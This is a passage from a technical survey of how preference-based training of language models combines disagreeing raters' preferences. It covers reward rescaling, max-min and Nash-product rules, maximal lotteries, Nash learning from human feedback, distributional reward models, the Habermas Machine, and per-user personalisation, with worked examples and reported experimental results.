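| Nash product | Y (0, 12, 0) | Y (0, 0.4, 0) | X (50, 42, 0) | X (100, 72, 0) |
| Max-min | Y (0, 2, 0) | Y (0, 0.6, 0) | Y (5, 6, 0) | X (10, 6, 0) |

The raw sum picks X because person 1's numbers are larger. Scaling each person's values to run from 0 to 1 removes that advantage and makes Y the winner. The Nash product picks Y on either scale, but adding 5 to all of person 2's values makes it pick X. Max-min switches from Y to X once the added constant exceeds 6.

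A person's comparisons do not determine the zero point of their reward scale, and they determine its unit only relative to the noise in the person's choices. Comparison data alone therefore cannot determine which column is correct.

The fitting procedure also affects the scale of each person's reward. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do. Suppose two raters always choose the shorter of two responses that differ by one unit of length, and the penalty is half the squared weight. The fitted weight on brevity is then about 2.1 for a rater who made 20 comparisons and 3.4 for one who made 100. If their rewards are added without rescaling, the second rater counts about 1.6 times as much, even though both always make the same choice.

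When Poddar and colleagues trained a single policy to serve many users, the fitted rewards had very different ranges for different users, which disrupted training. They used a model that classifies pairs of options to bring the rewards into a limited range. They did this to make optimisation stable, and needed no moral justification because their policy adapts to each user and does not have to settle on one answer for everyone.

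### A family of rules between the average and the minimum

Park and colleagues do combine people's rewards into one. Their rules have a single parameter, α:

R_α(y) = (1/α) × ln[(exp(α r_1(y)) + … + exp(α r_N(y))) / N].

At α = 0 the formula becomes the average. As α falls towards −∞ it approaches the lowest reward that anyone gives the response, and as α rises towards +∞ it approaches the highest. In the example, X has the highest score at α = 0. At α = −1 the scores are 0.69 for X, 2.68 for Y and 0.64 for Z, so Y has the highest. The top response changes from X to Y at about α = −0.1.

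They choose this family because it satisfies six axioms from social choice theory. In their standard form, these are:

- monotonicity: if one person's reward rises and nobody's falls, the group's score rises
- symmetry: people's names do not matter
- continuity: a tiny change in rewards cannot make the score jump
- independence of unconcerned agents: people who are indifferent between two responses do not affect which one ranks higher
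- translation independence: adding the same constant to everyone's rewards leaves the ranking unchanged
- the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle: moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, does not lower the score.

The last axiom rules out positive values of α. With α = 1, rewards of 10 and 0 score 9.3, but rewards of 6 and 4 score 5.4.

The axioms help in choosing a rule once rewards are comparable, but none determines how to make them comparable. Translation independence covers only a constant added to everyone's rewards at once. When α is not zero, adding a constant to one person's rewards can change the winner. For example, with α = −1, adding 10 to person 2's values moves the choice from Y to X. This agrees with Shirali and colleagues' result that only weighted sums are unaffected by such changes.

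The effect of α also depends on the scale of the rewards. If everyone's rewards are ten times as large, α = −0.1 has the effect that α = −1 had before. With α = −1, a person whose reward for a response is 10 units below everyone else's has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much influence on its score as any other person. A developer who sets α without knowing how widely rewards vary cannot tell whether the rule is close to an average or close to a minimum.

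Park and colleagues also propose asking raters for probabilities. Instead of picking one answer, each rater i spreads 100% over the answers, and the pooled probability of answer a is proportional to

(P_1(a)^α + … + P_N(a)^α)^(1/α),

which becomes the geometric mean at α = 0 and the minimum as α falls towards −∞. They state that this matches their reward rule if raters follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, and if everyone's rewards share a lower bound.

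A shared lower bound does not seem to be enough to determine the result. In one of their examples, all raters but one give the first of two answers 20%, and the other gives it 60%. The minimum rule takes 20% for the first answer and 40% for the second, so the pooled opinion is one third to two thirds. Using the logarithm of each stated probability as the reward gives the same result. But if each rater's rewards are shifted so that the lowest is 0, which doesn't change the rater's opinion, the minimum is 0 for both answers and the pooled opinion becomes 50–50.

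Zhong and others studied multi-party RLHF at about the same time, in 2024, with three objectives: the sum, the Nash product and leximin, which compares the worst-off people first and breaks ties by the next worst-off. According to Park and colleagues, these rules keep the same choice when rewards are rescaled but not when they are shifted, while Park and colleagues' own rules do the reverse. Zhong and others also considered the version of the Nash product from John Nash's bargaining theory, which first subtracts each person's lowest reward, so shifting a person's rewards doesn't change the choice. In the table's third column, subtracting the minimum turns person 2's values back into 0, 2 and 3, and Y wins again.

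The drawback is that the result depends on each person's worst response. Suppose the developer adds a response D, which person 1 values at 5 and person 2 at −5. Both people prefer Y to D, but subtracting the new minimum changes person 2's values for X, Y and Z to 5, 7 and 8, and X then has the highest product. In a chatbot, the worst response depends on which bad answers the developer happened to sample.

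### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that no single reward can serve a divided population, and they support this with a theorem. Let η be a group's share of the raters, and let ε measure how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. If one group picks a response 90% of the time and the other picks it 30% of the time, for example, the distance on that pair is 0.6. The alignment gap is the difference between what a group gets from the policy that suits it best and what it gets from the policy trained on the pooled reward, where both amounts include the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The theorem is

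alignment gap ≥ c × ε × (1 − η) / λ²,

where λ is the strength of that penalty and c depends on the features of the responses and on the policy.

The pooled loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by group size. The pooled reward therefore differs from each group's own reward, and more so for small groups. When the rewards differ, the trained policies differ too. With an 80–20 split, the lower bound on the gap is four times as large for the minority as for the majority.

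"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because the theorem compares the pooled policy with a policy made for one group alone. When groups want different things, no single policy can match the tailored policy for every group, so the max-min policy has an alignment gap too. The theorem does show that pooled training leaves a larger gap for small and unusual groups.

The method uses the reward models fitted to each group to train one policy to maximize the lowest group's reward. At each step, it calculates the current policy's average reward under each group's model, then updates the policy to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The lowest group may change from one step to the next.

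Max-min compares people's average rewards over the policy's responses, so a policy can raise the minimum by mixing responses. In the example with two people, the best single response under max-min is Y, which gives person 2 only 2 units. A policy that gives Y 43% of the time and Z, person 2's favorite, 57% of the time earns an average of 2.57 units for each person. If each person's values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the best policy instead gives Y 94% of the time and X, person 1's favorite, 6% of the time. The choice of scale therefore changes whose favorite the policy mixes with Y.

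Chakraborty and colleagues do not rescale or shift the fitted group rewards. A developer could add 10 to every score in one group's reward model without changing how well it fits that group's comparisons. That group's reward might never be the lowest, and training would then serve only the other groups. The researchers justify using the minimum by the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which maximises the utility of the worst-off, but they do not justify the scale on which they decide who is worst off.

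In their small experiment, GPT-2 learned to write film reviews. The simulated majority, 80% of raters, preferred positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while the minority preferred short ones and hardly cared about sentiment. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews. The max-min policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. This case favors the max-min policy because the two preferences are compatible, so the policy could satisfy the minority with almost no loss to the majority.

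The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. When both groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 then compared the trained policies with the original model on 50 prompts, according to each group's preferences. The table shows how often the trained policy won in each of three datasets. Group B is the minority in the uneven data.

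| Dataset and group | Max-min | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| First, B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second, A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second, B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third, A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third, B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Max-min improved the minority's result by 10 to 15 points over pooled training on the ten-to-one data. With 50 prompts and one verdict each, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so no single difference is conclusive, although the minority improved in all three datasets. Balancing the groups before ordinary pooled training gave the minority between about half and four fifths of that improvement, so a developer who can identify the groups could get much of the benefit by giving each group equal weight. Group A did no worse under max-min, which again suggests that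 the simulated tastes were easy to reconcile.

### One vector for a model's effects on everyone

Wojtowicz and colleagues provide a way to calculate what any such rule does to each person. For a query that offers responses y and z, let φ(y) be the list of y's features and p the probability that the model picks y. The model's impact is then

impact = average over queries of (p − ½) × (φ(y) − φ(z)).

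Impact is a list with one number per feature, showing how much more of that feature the model delivers than picking one of the two responses at random would. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight on the feature. In the Community Alignment data, 15 numbers therefore determine a model's effect on all 2,387 raters, given their weights.

This definition removes one of the two sources of arbitrariness, the zero point. Only differences between responses matter, so adding a constant to someone's utilities changes nothing, and for everybody, zero means doing as well as under a coin toss. The other source remains, because the unit is still each person's own choice noise. Wojtowicz and colleagues add up welfare in these units with weights that the developer chooses, citing Harsanyi's theorem to justify the sum. As the second section explained, that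 theorem is compatible with any positive weights, so it cannot justify a particular unit.

The possible impacts form a convex set with flat sides, and total welfare is a linear function of impact, so finding the best model is a linear program. A developer can add any linear limit on welfare. The researchers' main example is harm-bounded alignment, which maximises total welfare while keeping each person's welfare at or above a floor.

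In the chatbot example, 80% of users gain 1 unit from getting response B instead of A, and 20% gain 10 from getting A instead of B. The policy with the highest total always gives A. Relative to a coin toss, each majority user loses 0.5 and each minority user gains 5, for an average gain of 0.6. If the floor on each user's change from the coin toss is −0.25, the best policy gives B a quarter of the time, and the average gain falls to 0.3. If the floor is 0, only the coin toss satisfies it, so the average gain is 0.

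Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model with floors is the same as one that maximises a weighted sum, with extra weight only for people whose welfare would otherwise fall below their floor. In the example, the majority's weight rises from 0.8 to 2.0 to match the minority's 0.2 × 10. The extra weight, 1.2, is also the rate at which average welfare falls as the floor rises. Raising the floor from −0.5 to 0 therefore lowers average welfare by 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, to zero.

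Floors reduce the total reward less when the chatbot answers several kinds of question, because they apply to a person's average over all queries. Suppose half the queries are of a second kind, where each majority user gains 3 from response C over D and each minority user gains 1 from D over C. The policy with the highest total gives A to the first kind and C to the second. Majority users gain 0.5 on average and minority users 2.25, so a floor of 0 has no effect. Averaging also weakens the protection, because low-income students who never hear about the Pell Grant would be above the floor if they liked the chatbot's other answers enough.

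Some floors also do not depend on the unit of utility. Multiplying a person's utilities by ten does not change whether they do better than a coin toss, so a floor of 0 means the same on any scale. So does a floor that limits each person's loss to, say, 5% of the most they could have gained. Max-min is the special case in which everyone's floor is the highest level that all can reach together, and that floor does depend on the unit.

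Another option lets people accept a loss in proportion to the gain for society. With a public-spirit parameter γ between 0 and 1, a model is acceptable if, for every person,

(1 − γ) × (the person's loss) ≤ γ × (the gain in average welfare).

At γ = 0, nobody may lose anything. In the first version of the chatbot example, the average gain of 0.6 justifies the majority's loss of 0.5 only if γ is at least 0.45.

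### The test on 2,387 raters

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared aggregation rules on the Community Alignment raters who had made at least 20 comparisons. They tested pooled training, the policy with the highest total, a random dictatorship with equal weights, and floors of several heights. The first two left some raters worse off than a coin toss would, and the random dictatorship also harmed some raters. The raters at risk are those whose preferences run against the model's overall direction, and making the model's choices more deterministic increases their losses.

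The random dictatorship reached 74% of the best possible total, but only 58% in the trolley-problem data. However, it spread welfare more evenly than the other two rules without floors when choices were nearly deterministic.

With floors, no rater fell below the chosen level, and average welfare declined as the floor approached 0. A few raters caused most of this decline because their preferences were so far from everyone else's that the model had to change to keep them above the floor. Removing such a person from the population raised everyone else's welfare. Limiting each rater's loss to 5% of their own best case produced the same pattern.

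It is uncertain which raters these are. The researchers split each person's comparisons into two random halves and estimated from each half how much one person's presence reduces another's welfare. In the Community Alignment data, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. When the researchers repeated the analysis with squared features added, individual raters' welfare under the two versions correlated at 0.79. Total welfare was less sensitive, since deploying the simple version when the richer one was true would reduce it by 4%.

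### Outliers and the drawing of groups

Max-min has the same drawback as the floors, but more severely. It considers only the lowest welfare, so it ignores how many people hold each preference. If one user in the chatbot example preferred A and a million preferred B, max-min would still require a coin toss, because any policy that favored B would leave that one user's welfare below zero. The same happens in Park and colleagues' example with stated probabilities, where one dissenting rater raises the first answer's probability from 20% to 33% whether there are three raters or three million. With 100 raters, the geometric mean would raise it only to 20.3%. A rater could also exploit max-min by exaggerating, as a later section discusses.

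Estimation error makes the problem worse. Suppose all 2,387 raters would fare equally well under a policy, and the developer estimates each person's welfare with an error that follows a bell curve. The lowest estimate would typically be about 3.5 standard deviations below the true value. Max-min would then steer the policy towards whoever's estimate happened to be lowest. Raters with few comparisons would tend to have the lowest estimates because their errors are largest.

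Chakraborty and colleagues avoid most of this by taking the minimum over groups, since a group's reward rests on many people's comparisons. But the outcome then depends on how the population is divided. If the chatbot's users are grouped by whether they prefer A or B, max-min requires a coin toss. If they are grouped by age instead, with the same 80–20 split in every age band, each group's pooled reward favors B. Max-min then always gives B, and the 20% with the most at stake lose the protection the rule was supposed to provide. A faction that gets itself recognized as a separate group gains as much influence as the rest of the population, while a faction inside a larger group has its preferences pooled by Borda count again.

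Using a clustering algorithm to divide people removes some of this discretion, but the developer still has to choose the number of groups. If the developer chooses two and the population contains factions of 60%, 35% and 5%, the best fit will usually separate the two large factions and merge the smallest into one of them. Taking the minimum across groups will then not protect the smallest faction separately. Using more groups could separate it, but would also create small groups whose rewards are as noisy as those of individuals.

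Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, but point out that pooled training already sets such weights implicitly. Their method lets the developer or a critic calculate who would lose under a proposed set of weights before anyone trains the model.

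## Methods that do without a single score

Every method so far gives each response one score, whether the developer fits that score to pooled votes or builds it from people's separate rewards. Scores always put responses in an order, but a group's votes sometimes don't. For example, a majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, and any set of scores then contradicts at least one of those majorities.

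### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose Ann ranks three responses A, B, C, Bob ranks them B, C, A, and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Ann and Carla prefer A to B, Ann and Bob prefer B to C, and Bob and Carla prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed majority voting in 1785. The cycle comes from combining the votes, since each person's own ranking is consistent.

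To match these majorities, a reward model would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). The first two imply r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third. Pooled training gives all three responses equal scores, because each wins three of its six votes. The model then predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, although the real split is 67–33. When the scores are equal, only the penalty for moving away from the starting model affects the language model's training, so people get the same mix of answers the starting model gave.

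Real vote shares are rarely exactly tied, and small differences between them can completely change which response a score-maximising policy gives. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three types of people whose preferences form a cycle, with one type slightly less common than the other two. The reward model scores one response marginally higher, so a policy that maximises the score always gives that response. If the rarer type becomes slightly more common than the others, the policy switches entirely to a different response.

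### The majority-margin game

One way out is to choose a probability for each response instead of a winner. Define the majority margin of y over z as

M(y, z) = P(y, z) − P(z, y),

where P(y, z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z. In the cycle, A's margin over B is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Now imagine two players who each pick a response in secret, after which the first player scores the margin of their response over the other player's. With Ann, Bob and Carla as voters, this is rock-paper-scissors. Anyone who always picks A loses to an opponent who picks C, so a sensible player randomises.

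A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses whose average margin is at least zero against every other distribution. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. It is enough to check the lottery against each single response, because its margin against any mixture is an average of those. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The three conditions are

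- against A: c/3 − b/3 ≥ 0
- against B: a/3 − c/3 ≥ 0
- against C: b/3 − a/3 ≥ 0.

So c is at least b, b is at least a, and a is at least c. All three must be equal, so each response gets a probability of one third.

When the margins in a three-way cycle differ, the lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier ranked-pairs example, 70% preferred x to y, 65% preferred y to z and 60% preferred z to x, so the margins are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The lottery therefore picks x with probability 33%, y with 22% and z with 44%. Ranked pairs put z last, but the lottery picks it most often. Only y beats z, and the lottery seldom picks y because x beats it so heavily.

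*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that such a game always has a solution and that its value is zero, since neither player has an advantage. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it all the probability. In the five-rater example, where three people rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, the lottery always picks A, while pooled training puts B first.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues for using maximal lotteries to train language models. It cites a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that this is the only probabilistic rule to satisfy a version of Arrow's conditions. The result avoids Arrow's impossibility because the group may choose a lottery and its preferences need not form a ranking. Independence of irrelevant alternatives then means that C cannot affect how the group compares A with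 B, though it can affect how often the lottery picks each. If C is removed from the cycle, A still beats B by two to one, but A's probability rises from a third to 100%.

Their experiment used the same five-rater group, with blue, red and green in place of responses A, B and C. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, for its favorite color. They then trained one copy of the model with ordinary RLHF and another with an algorithm that approximates the maximal lottery, each on 2,048 simulated comparisons.

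| Simulated raters | Ordinary RLHF | Maximal-lottery training |
|---|---|---|
| Five raters, three colors | Red nearly always | Blue nearly always |
| The same five, without green | Blue nearly always | Blue nearly always |
| Ann, Bob and Carla's cycle | One arbitrary color | Each color about a third of the time |

The results match the theory for both methods. The test used one prompt and three one-word answers, so it checks whether the training algorithms do what the mathematics predicts, but doesn't measure how often raters' votes on real text form cycles.

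### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to write out the margin game and solve it. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, trains the model toward the solution instead. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first of two responses to a prompt. Because the preference model scores pairs, it can represent a cycle. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its prediction for A against B also doesn't depend on whether the dataset includes C. A reward model lacks this property because each response's score depends on which other responses it was compared with.

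The two players now choose policies, π and π′, and the first player's payoff is the chance that people prefer a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The game is symmetric, so at equilibrium both can use the same policy, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. For a single prompt, this policy is the maximal lottery.

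As in ordinary RLHF, the developer wants to stay close to the starting model π₀, so each player pays a penalty for drifting from it:

payoff = P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, π₀) + τ KL(π′, π₀),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The margin game can have many solutions when votes tie, but Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Economists call it a quantal response equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out. Setting each player's slope to zero gives its form:

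π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(P(y beats π) / τ).

Ordinary RLHF has nearly the same solution, but with the fixed score r(y) in the exponent. Here the exponent contains the probability that y beats a response from the trained policy, so y's value falls as the policy produces more of the responses that beat it.

To find this policy, the developer can let the model play against itself, but simple self-play may never settle. In the cycle, a policy that mostly gives A shifts to C, which beats A, then to B, which beats C, and then back to A. The average of all these past policies approaches the equilibrium, but computing it requires storing dozens of copies of a large language model, which takes a lot of memory.

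The algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, Nash-MD, needs only the current policy and the starting model. At each step it

1. blends the two by multiplying powers of their probabilities, with a small weight on the starting model, and uses the blend as the opponent;
2. raises the probability of responses that tend to beat the opponent, starting from the blend.

Repeatedly pulling the policy toward the starting model damps the circling, so the latest policy itself converges. After T steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, reducing this bound to 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps. The theorem assumes that the vote shares are known exactly and that the policy has a separate probability for every response. For a real language model, the researchers sample one response from the policy and one from the opponent. The reward is the preference model's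 prediction minus one half, minus the penalty.

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. Every trained model beat the starting model at least 94% of the time. The best version, with a weight of 0.125 on the starting model, beat ordinary RLHF in 60% of comparisons. Pure self-play beat RLHF in 49%, and training only against the fixed starting model beat it in 15%. Munos and colleagues say these figures are not meant to show one method is superior, because the two pipelines rely on different learned models and they did not tune each method separately. Because one language model was the only judge, the experiment also did not test how the method handles disagreement among people.

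### The smallest worst-case loss

The stronger argument for Nash learning is that the distortion it guarantees is exactly D, as Gölz and colleagues prove. D, which is 5 when β = 10, is the limit from the section on strength of preference, and no rule can guarantee a lower distortion from one anonymous comparison per person. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reproduces the proof, which takes only a few lines.

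Take a rater with utility u for one response and v for another, both between 0 and 1. The rater's expected vote margin for the first is 2σ(β(u − v)) − 1. For a gap between 0 and 1, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has a slope of 1/4, and above the straight line to its value at a gap of 1. The slope of that line is ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. It follows that

2σ(β(u − v)) − 1 ≤ 2β(u/4 − ℓv).

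Now let u come from the Nash policy's responses and v from those of the best possible policy, and average over all raters. The Nash policy never loses on average, so the left side is at least zero, and so is the right side. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least 4ℓ times the best achievable. With β = 10, ℓ is 0.05, so the Nash policy gets at least a fifth of the best average.

The proof still works if every policy has to stay near the starting model, because the best permitted policy is then one of the permitted opponents. How often raters saw each pair doesn't matter either. In the earlier example where comparisons with a third response M made up most of the data, pooled training scored L above K although 73% of raters preferred K. Nash learning uses the direct vote between K and L and chooses K.

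Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't improve the guarantee. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit then applies to any rule that, roughly speaking, avoids choosing a response that loses every majority contest. This includes Borda count and the maximal lottery. Neither takes into account which answers came from the same person, so neither can use the extra information about how strong each person's preferences are.

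With only two responses, Nash learning and pooled training favor the same one, so in the chatbot example both choose the majority's response, B. The guarantee limits how bad the outcome can be in the worst population, but it doesn't help the low-income students who need to read about the Pell Grant.

### Fifty-one percent and near-duplicates

If A and B are the only responses and 51% of raters prefer A, then A is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery never picks B. The lottery spreads probability over several responses when majorities contradict one another, as when they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but not just because people disagree.

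The penalty for leaving the starting model softens this. With two responses and a share p for A, the equilibrium formula simplifies to

odds of A to B = (starting odds) × exp((p − ½) / τ).

If 51% of people prefer A and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives A 73% of the time at τ = 0.01 and 99.995% of the time at τ = 0.001. The strength of the penalty, τ, determines how often the model gives the minority's preferred answer, as in ordinary RLHF.

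Near-duplicates cause a problem for the same reason. Maximal lotteries ignore exact copies but not near-copies. Suppose 50.1% of raters prefer Y to X, so the lottery always gives Y, and the developer adds a reworded X that 50.1% prefer to Y. If the rewording also does at least as well as X in a direct vote, all the probability can move to it, so a net change of two raters in a thousand can switch the lottery to the opposite answer. Procaccia and colleagues' weighted Bradley–Terry loss, which counts crowded responses less, does not have this problem.

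Maximal lotteries handle the bland-answer case differently from Borda count. Pooled training gives the evasive answer a higher score than X and Y, the two answers that each please half the raters. In the margin game, all three answers tie, so any mixture of them is a maximal lottery. With the penalty, the policy mostly keeps the starting model's proportions of the three.

### A spread of scores for each response

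A developer can also keep the Bradley–Terry style of scoring and record how much people disagree. In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each response's score with a probability distribution over scores, meant to show how its utility varies across raters or rating standards. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean m(y) and standard deviation s(y), and the chance that a rater prefers y to z is

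Φ((m(y) − m(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

Training can detect a wide spread from the pattern of votes. In the simulation described earlier, a divisive response wins half its comparisons with every uncontested response, however good or bad, while an uncontested response always beats worse uncontested responses and loses to better ones. The method correctly gave a wide spread only to the divisive responses.

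The spread also yields a test for a whole dataset, borrowed from regression. Let V₁ be the variance of the mean scores across responses and V₂ the average variance of the scores within a response. Then

r² = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

is the proportion of variation in utility that the response itself explains, and the rest comes from information the model cannot see. The researchers computed r² on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, without telling the model which were which.

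| Training data | r², bell-curve version | r², evenly spaced version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detect the mixture, but r² depends heavily on the version. A developer would therefore need comparison data like the first two rows before taking a single value such as 0.53 as proof of disagreement.

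The researchers then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so a response had to look acceptable by nearly every standard to score well. On jailbreak prompts, this rule cut the share of cases where the evenly spaced version scored the harmful answer higher from 32% to 13%. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts stayed at 66%. The rule cut the bell-curve version's rate from 31% to 20%, but its accuracy fell by two points. The ordinary reward model's rate was 25%, so learning a distribution helped only when combined with the cautious rule.

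Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, apply similar caution after training. The model generates several candidate answers, and the method picks one using the formula Park and colleagues use for their rules between the average and the minimum. With α = −1, an answer worth 4 to everyone beats one worth 10 to half of users and nothing to the rest. They report less disagreement and similar average quality. Several people's ratings of each candidate are seldom available when the model is in use, so the method usually estimates disagreement by perturbing a reward model and measuring how much its scores change.

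Avoiding responses with a wide spread favors bland answers even more than Borda count does. The rule would penalize the Pell Grant information, which matters a great deal to some students and bores others.

### Ensembles that reproduce the split

Another approach keeps several complete reward models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern and others look for a small ensemble that is pairwise calibrated, meaning that for every pair of responses y and z, the share of members that score y above z equals the share of people who prefer y to z. This avoids sorting raters into groups first, and each member still gives a coherent policy.

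Two members are enough for the five-rater group. One has a weight of 60% and ranks A, B, C in that order, and the other has a weight of 40% and ranks B, C, A. For Ann, Bob and Carla, three members with equal weights reproduce all three two-to-one majorities, which no single score can do. The developer needs the vote share on each pair but not the names of the raters.

A small ensemble can closely approximate the share of people who prefer each option in a pair. Suppose each of its k members has the preferences of a rater drawn at random from the population. On a pair where a share p prefers y, the ensemble's estimate of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 members, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 10 percentage points, even if the population contains thousands of different rankings. Learning such members from text and sparse labels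 is harder.

An ensemble can match the vote share on every pair without identifying the population, because vote shares don't show which preferences occur together in one person. If half of people rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same is true if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B. An ensemble built on one of these populations is therefore perfectly calibrated for the other, even though the compromise that everyone ranks second is B in the first and A in the second.

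Halpern and colleagues list four ways to use the members: show the user several answers side by side, condense them into a consensus statement, choose the member closest to the user's stated preferences, or draw a member at random for each reply. Random draws preserve variety, which could help in creative writing. But they are also a random dictatorship, with the possible welfare losses described earlier, and if 2% of people like an insulting answer, about 2% of replies will be insulting.

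### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system for writing consensus statements is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler and others described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by exchanging reasons under fair conditions.

Each participant in a small group writes an opinion on a political question. One language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate group statements. A second, the personal reward model, uses each participant's opinion to predict how much that participant would agree with each candidate. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each person, combines the rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method, and shows the group the winner. Participants write criticisms, and the process runs again with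 these as additional input.

The Schulze method compares chains of majority wins. A chain is as strong as its narrowest majority, and x ranks above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x. In the ranked-pairs example, the chain from x to y has strength 70 and the chain back, through z, has strength 60. The ranking is again x, y, z.

In this design, each predicted reward affects only one person's ranking of the statements, so multiplying Ann's rewards by ten or adding a constant has no effect, and the system needs no common unit. The Schulze method also ignores exact clones, which helps when a language model writes the candidates. Like other ranking methods, it ignores how strongly people feel, so a participant who finds a statement intolerable counts the same as one who finds it slightly worse than another.

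The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. After deliberating, participants often moved toward a shared position. The researchers compared the texts numerically and found that successful statements made room for dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's. They replicated the findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative British sample.

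A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the results show that people liked the statements and moved closer together, but not that the positions they agreed on were wise. The system also combines the views of only a handful of people, who each write down a view and can object to the draft. Raters who label answers for a chatbot with millions of users have no comparable chance to state their views and object.

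### A different answer for each user

When people want different answers, the simplest solution may be to give each person the answer they prefer. Brodkey and colleagues illustrate the potential gain with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values its favorite response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats both types the same gets an average utility of 0.5, but a policy that uses each user's type to choose the response gets 1. In the chatbot example, students who need the Pell Grant could read about it, and other customers could get the shorter answer.

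GLHF extends Nash learning to groups the system can recognize from account settings, custom instructions or memory. The groups may overlap, so training a separate policy for each one would not work. A young Canadian nurse, for example, belongs to three groups but gets one answer. Training a policy for each combination of groups is also impractical, because K groups could form 2ᴷ combinations, most with little data. GLHF keeps one lottery per group and combines the lotteries of a user's groups to produce that user's policy. It updates the lotteries from one comparison per person.

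Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, all groups simultaneously get the best possible worst-case distortion, measured against the best single policy for each group. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. Covering a group with 5% of users takes about 20 times as many comparisons overall as covering only the population as a whole. Including a response from the current policy in every pair reduces the amount needed. With 100 candidate responses, the factor that depends on the number of responses falls from 4,950 to 99.

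The guarantee improves when a group's members want similar things. If a group's best policy gives its members an average of 0.02 less than their personal favorites would, GLHF with β = 10 falls at most 0.08 short of that policy, apart from sampling error. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case limit is the same as with no groups. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning.

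Personalisation suits preferences that affect only the person who holds them, such as a taste in coffee or the length, tone, and amount of mathematics they want in an answer. It is not enough when one response affects many people. A hospital that allocates kidneys with an AI system produces one ranking of patients, and a city that asks for a draft noise ordinance needs one draft. In such cases, someone has to combine the preferences of everyone affected, and knowing each person's preferences better does not remove the conflict between them.

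Personalized answers can also affect other people in ways that raters don't see. Suppose each of 100 users gains 1 from answers that flatter their own political side, but loses 0.02 for every other user who is flattered, because flattery makes public debate slightly worse. Every user would choose flattery in a comparison. If all of them get it, each gains 1 and loses 99 × 0.02 = 1.98, so everyone is worse off than if no one had been flattered. The problem is starker with harmful requests, where the person who asks for help with harassment is satisfied and the victim is not among the raters.

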